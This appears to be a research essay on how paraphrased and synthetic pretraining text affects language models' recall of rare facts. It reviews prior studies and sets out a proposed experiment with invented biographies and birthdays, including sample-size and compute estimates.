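Paraphrases raised the average score by 1.32 points but left the TriviaQA score almost unchanged, so a higher average doesn't show that the model learned more trivia. Rewriting pages as word problems raised the TriviaQA score by nearly three points, even though it probably removes many of the pages' facts. Some of that gain may come from practice at answering questions rather than from seeing facts more often.

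These runs use the same number of tokens but not necessarily the same number of source documents. A run trained on originals and their rewordings may cover fewer sources than one trained only on originals, so the number of sources and how often each source's content appears can change together.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the larger differences in the averages. Niklaus and colleagues repeated one comparison with nine combinations of random seeds at each of four model sizes. Adding tables written by SmolLM2 raised the average by 4.71 to 5.23 points, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.49. A single test such as TriviaQA probably varies more than an average of 12 tests, so smaller differences on it are less certain.

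High scores also don't require accurate training text. In a sample of mathematical word problems, 57.3% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, compared with 78.9% of Qwen 3's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. This suggests that benchmark averages may be a poor way to detect factual errors such as false birthdays.

### Prediction error can hide a missing birthday

Kang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, but their main measure was prediction error on 14 kinds of English text and Wikipedia articles. Training on rephrased web pages alone was no faster than training on original web text. In large training runs, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5–10 times faster than web text alone.

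They also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords, with no source document to supply the facts. Training on these chapters alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text. A mix with one-third chapters beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two-thirds chapters did worse.

The best share of synthetic text seems to depend on the measure. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary prose, which web text resembles more closely than tables or word problems do. In a finer search, they found the lowest error with about 30% rephrased text. On Niklaus and colleagues' question-based tests, the average score rose from 15.8 with 30% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, then stayed roughly level up to 90%.

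Average prediction error is too coarse to show whether a model knows a rare fact. Suppose a model knows the year of Edda Thorvik's birth but has no idea of the day. It gives the correct day a probability of about 1/365, which costs ln 365, or 5.9 nats, compared with a model that is certain. If one such fact occurs in every 20,000 tokens, failing to learn any of them raises the average error by:

5.9 / 20,000 ≈ 0.0003 nats per token

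Kang and colleagues' formula for predicting error from the number of training tokens was off by about 0.4% on runs not used to fit it. At typical error levels, that is more than ten times the effect of all the missing birthdays.

### Rewriting a small collection of sources

The experiments by Yu and Xiong come closer to testing source count, because they compare a small set of documents with a much larger one. Yu and Xiong gave each model about a tenth of the text that standard estimates recommend for its size. Their method, SynPro, trains a small model to reword this text and turn it into other formats, such as questions and reasoning exercises. It rewards the small model for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model being pretrained can still learn from.

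| Training text | 400 million parameters, 0.8 billion source tokens | 1.1 billion parameters, 2.2 billion source tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source text, repeated | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Source text and rewordings (an earlier method, RePro) | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Source text, rewordings and other formats (SynPro) | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| New web text throughout | 51.2% | 55.6% |

The scores are averages over nine multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense and science. The larger SynPro model scored as well as one trained on many times more source text. The repetition runs were shorter because Yu and Xiong stopped them when further passes no longer reduced the error on separate text. They estimate that, in the two settings shown, SynPro got 3.7 to 5.2 times as much value from the same sources as repetition did.

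Rewriting can replace a large amount of new source text for general skills. But it can't supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the original 2.2 billion tokens, and none of the nine tests would reveal the gap.

Yu and Xiong also checked the rewriting model's output against its sources. Before SynPro's training, 34.8% of the texts in new formats were faithful, and 57.0% gave an incorrect or unsupported answer. After it, 96.1% were faithful. When they trained the rewriting model without the reward for faithfulness, 55.0% of these texts were faithful, but the 400-million-parameter model's average score fell by only 1.8 points. False statements about obscure people could harm answers about those people much more without affecting these scores.

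### Paraphrased biographies in a large run

*Hubble* comes closest to comparing copied and reworded facts, because its researchers inserted the facts into the training data themselves. They paraphrased biographies with GPT-4.1 mini, then tried to extract personal details from the trained models.

When a prompt contained everything else about a person, training on paraphrases made the missing detail harder to extract, although accuracy was still 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on the original wording. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied text helps a model associate facts with names. But the advantage depended on the test format, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't produce the details in free writing.

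These results cover only successful recall, not how often the model gave a false detail or declined to answer.

### A test with sixteen exposures

A direct test would invent several thousand people like Thorvik and give each one an arbitrary birthday. Researchers would then train models that are alike except for how the birthdays reach 16 exposures:

- **Independent sources:** 16 documents about each person, such as an obituary, a club newsletter and a school register. Different writers produce them from the bare facts, without seeing one another's work.
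- **Reworded source:** one document about each person, reworded 16 times.
- **Copied source:** one document about each person, copied 16 times.
- **Questions without refusals:** one document about each person, turned into 16 texts with questions and answers.
- **Questions with refusals:** the same 16 texts, plus questions about other invented people that the text answers with "I don't know". In the version without refusals, answered questions about well-known subjects take their place, so that both versions contain equally many questions.

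Every run would also include people whose birthdays appear in just one document, read once, and an unseen set of people who appear in no document. The refusals must not use people from the unseen set, or the model could memorize which names to refuse.

Because the researchers invent every fact, "independent" describes how the documents were produced. The number of sources can affect learning only through differences in the text, such as different surrounding details. The rewordings should therefore keep the details of their single source, and the researchers should discard any version that omits the birthday. Document lengths and the spacing of exposures should also match across the runs.

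After training, the researchers would ask the model for each birthday in several new wordings and sort the responses into correct answers, false answers and abstentions. They should also record the probability the model assigns to each answer, to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

These are the predictions for false answers if only one of the two counts matters:

| Facts | Source count | Exposure count | If source count governs | If exposure count governs |
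|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 16 | 16 | Low | Low |
| Reworded source | 1 | 16 | As high as for facts read once | As low as for independent sources |
| Copied source | 1 | 16 | As high as for facts read once | As low as for independent sources |
| Questions without refusals | 1 | 16 | As high as for facts read once | As low as for independent sources |
| Questions with refusals | 1 | 16 | As high as for facts read once, apart from abstentions | As low as for independent sources, apart from abstentions |
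| Read once | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Unseen | 0 | 0 | Nearly all answers false, unless the model abstains | Nearly all answers false, unless the model abstains |

The earlier evidence makes the predictions based on exposure count more likely, with some extra benefit from varied wording. If variety matters a lot, copied facts will produce more false answers than reworded ones, and reworded facts will do about as well as facts from independent sources.

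Low false-answer rates for reworded facts wouldn't contradict the singleton bound, which comes from facts missing from the sample. Questions about unseen people test the models on such facts. If refusals teach a model to decline for new names too, the model trained with them should give fewer false birthdays for unseen people. It may also decline to give birthdays it has learned, so the researchers need to report correct answers alongside abstentions.

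The number of sources could still affect whether what a model learns is true, even if it doesn't affect how well the model learns it. A second version of the test could give each original document a 5% chance of misprinting the birthday. Most of sixteen independent documents would almost always have the correct date, whereas copies and faithful rewordings of a single document would repeat any misprint in it.

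### How many facts and runs

The number of facts depends on how small a difference the test should detect. Suppose the true rates of false answers are 20% in one arm (one version of the training text) and 23% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when none exists, each arm needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,900 facts

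This means 2,900 people with one tested fact each, because facts from the same biography aren't independent. Comparing three pairs of arms, with a stricter significance threshold for each, would raise the number to about 3,900. Detecting a larger difference, such as 20% versus 30%, takes only about 290 facts per arm. The source-count and exposure-count predictions may well differ by more than that, so the larger sample is mainly useful for detecting smaller differences, such as whether rewording beats copying.

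These figures leave out variation between training runs. With 2,900 facts per arm, chance differences between facts give the 3-point gap a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the false-answer rate also varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error becomes:

√(1.07² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 points

The chance of detecting the difference then falls from 80% to about 40%. Adding more facts wouldn't raise it, because every fact in a run shares the same model. About three runs per arm would restore the 80%, if each run uses new facts. The 1-point variation is an assumption, so a pilot would have to measure it.

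The pilot should also check that 16 exposures are enough for the model to learn anything. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added paraphrases of four fictional texts to the pretraining data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adjusting how often they appeared. The paraphrases totaled 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, and the final model answered only 25% of questions about the texts correctly. Sixteen documents of 200 tokens come to 3,200 tokens, about 2,000 times fewer than were used for each text. Bordt and Pawelczyk deliberately held learning to a slow schedule, so the same accuracy could be reached with fewer tokens than they used. But 16 exposures spread across a whole training run could easily leave accuracy close to chance in every arm.

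A safer plan is to resume training from a late checkpoint and place the exposures in the last 10 billion tokens, about 600 million tokens apart. Chang and colleagues saw gains accumulate when exposures were about 400 million tokens apart. The planted documents would make up roughly 0.1% of the text. Adding groups of facts with two, four and eight exposures would show how hallucination changes with frequency.

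### Sharing one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk show that researchers can often put several experiments into one training run. They trained a model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments, including planted knowledge, mathematical reasoning and deliberately leaked test questions. The experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens in total. The model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a matching model without the experiments. Five of the experiments reproduced the main findings of earlier studies.

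Sharing works only if the experiments are independent. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of experiment i, such as the share of false birthdays. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every i and every set T of other experiments:

Yᵢ with only experiment i has the same distribution as Yᵢ with i and T together

Before a full run, the researchers tested whether their experiments would affect one another. They resumed training from a saved snapshot, replaced about 1% of the training text with material from one experiment, and measured how the outcomes of all the experiments changed. They repeated this for each of the other experiments, then inserted all of the material at once. They found no significant dependence among their ten experiments, but they did find it between standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

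They advise caution when an experiment changes a large share of the training text or when two experiments target similar behavior. The arms of the birthday test all target the same behavior. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people greatly improved recall of other people who had only one, so rewording some birthdays could help a model recall the copied ones and so make copying look better than it is. Refusals could likewise change the model's answers about everyone in the run.

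Part of the dependence test would miss this problem, because a model trained only on the reworded people can't learn the copied people's birthdays. Its score on the copied people would barely change, so the two arms would look independent. Comparing the copied arm alone with all the arms together is more useful, because the reworded text helps only when the model also trains on the copied text.

Each arm should therefore have its own runs, which could also include unrelated experiments, such as one on mathematics. The people whose birthdays appear once provide a further check because their documents are identical in every arm. If models from the reworded runs give fewer false answers about them than models from the copied runs, the rewordings of other people's documents have probably helped.

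Separate runs needn't take much compute if they start from a snapshot of a partly trained model. Bordt and Pawelczyk's full run took 15 days on eight H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At the same speed, training on 10 billion tokens would take about 137 processor-hours, and 15 such runs (five arms, three times each) would take about 2,060. That is less than one full run, although it excludes writing the documents and testing the models. Runs from one snapshot also share their early training, so they would not show any effect of synthetic text at that stage or some of the variation between models trained from scratch.
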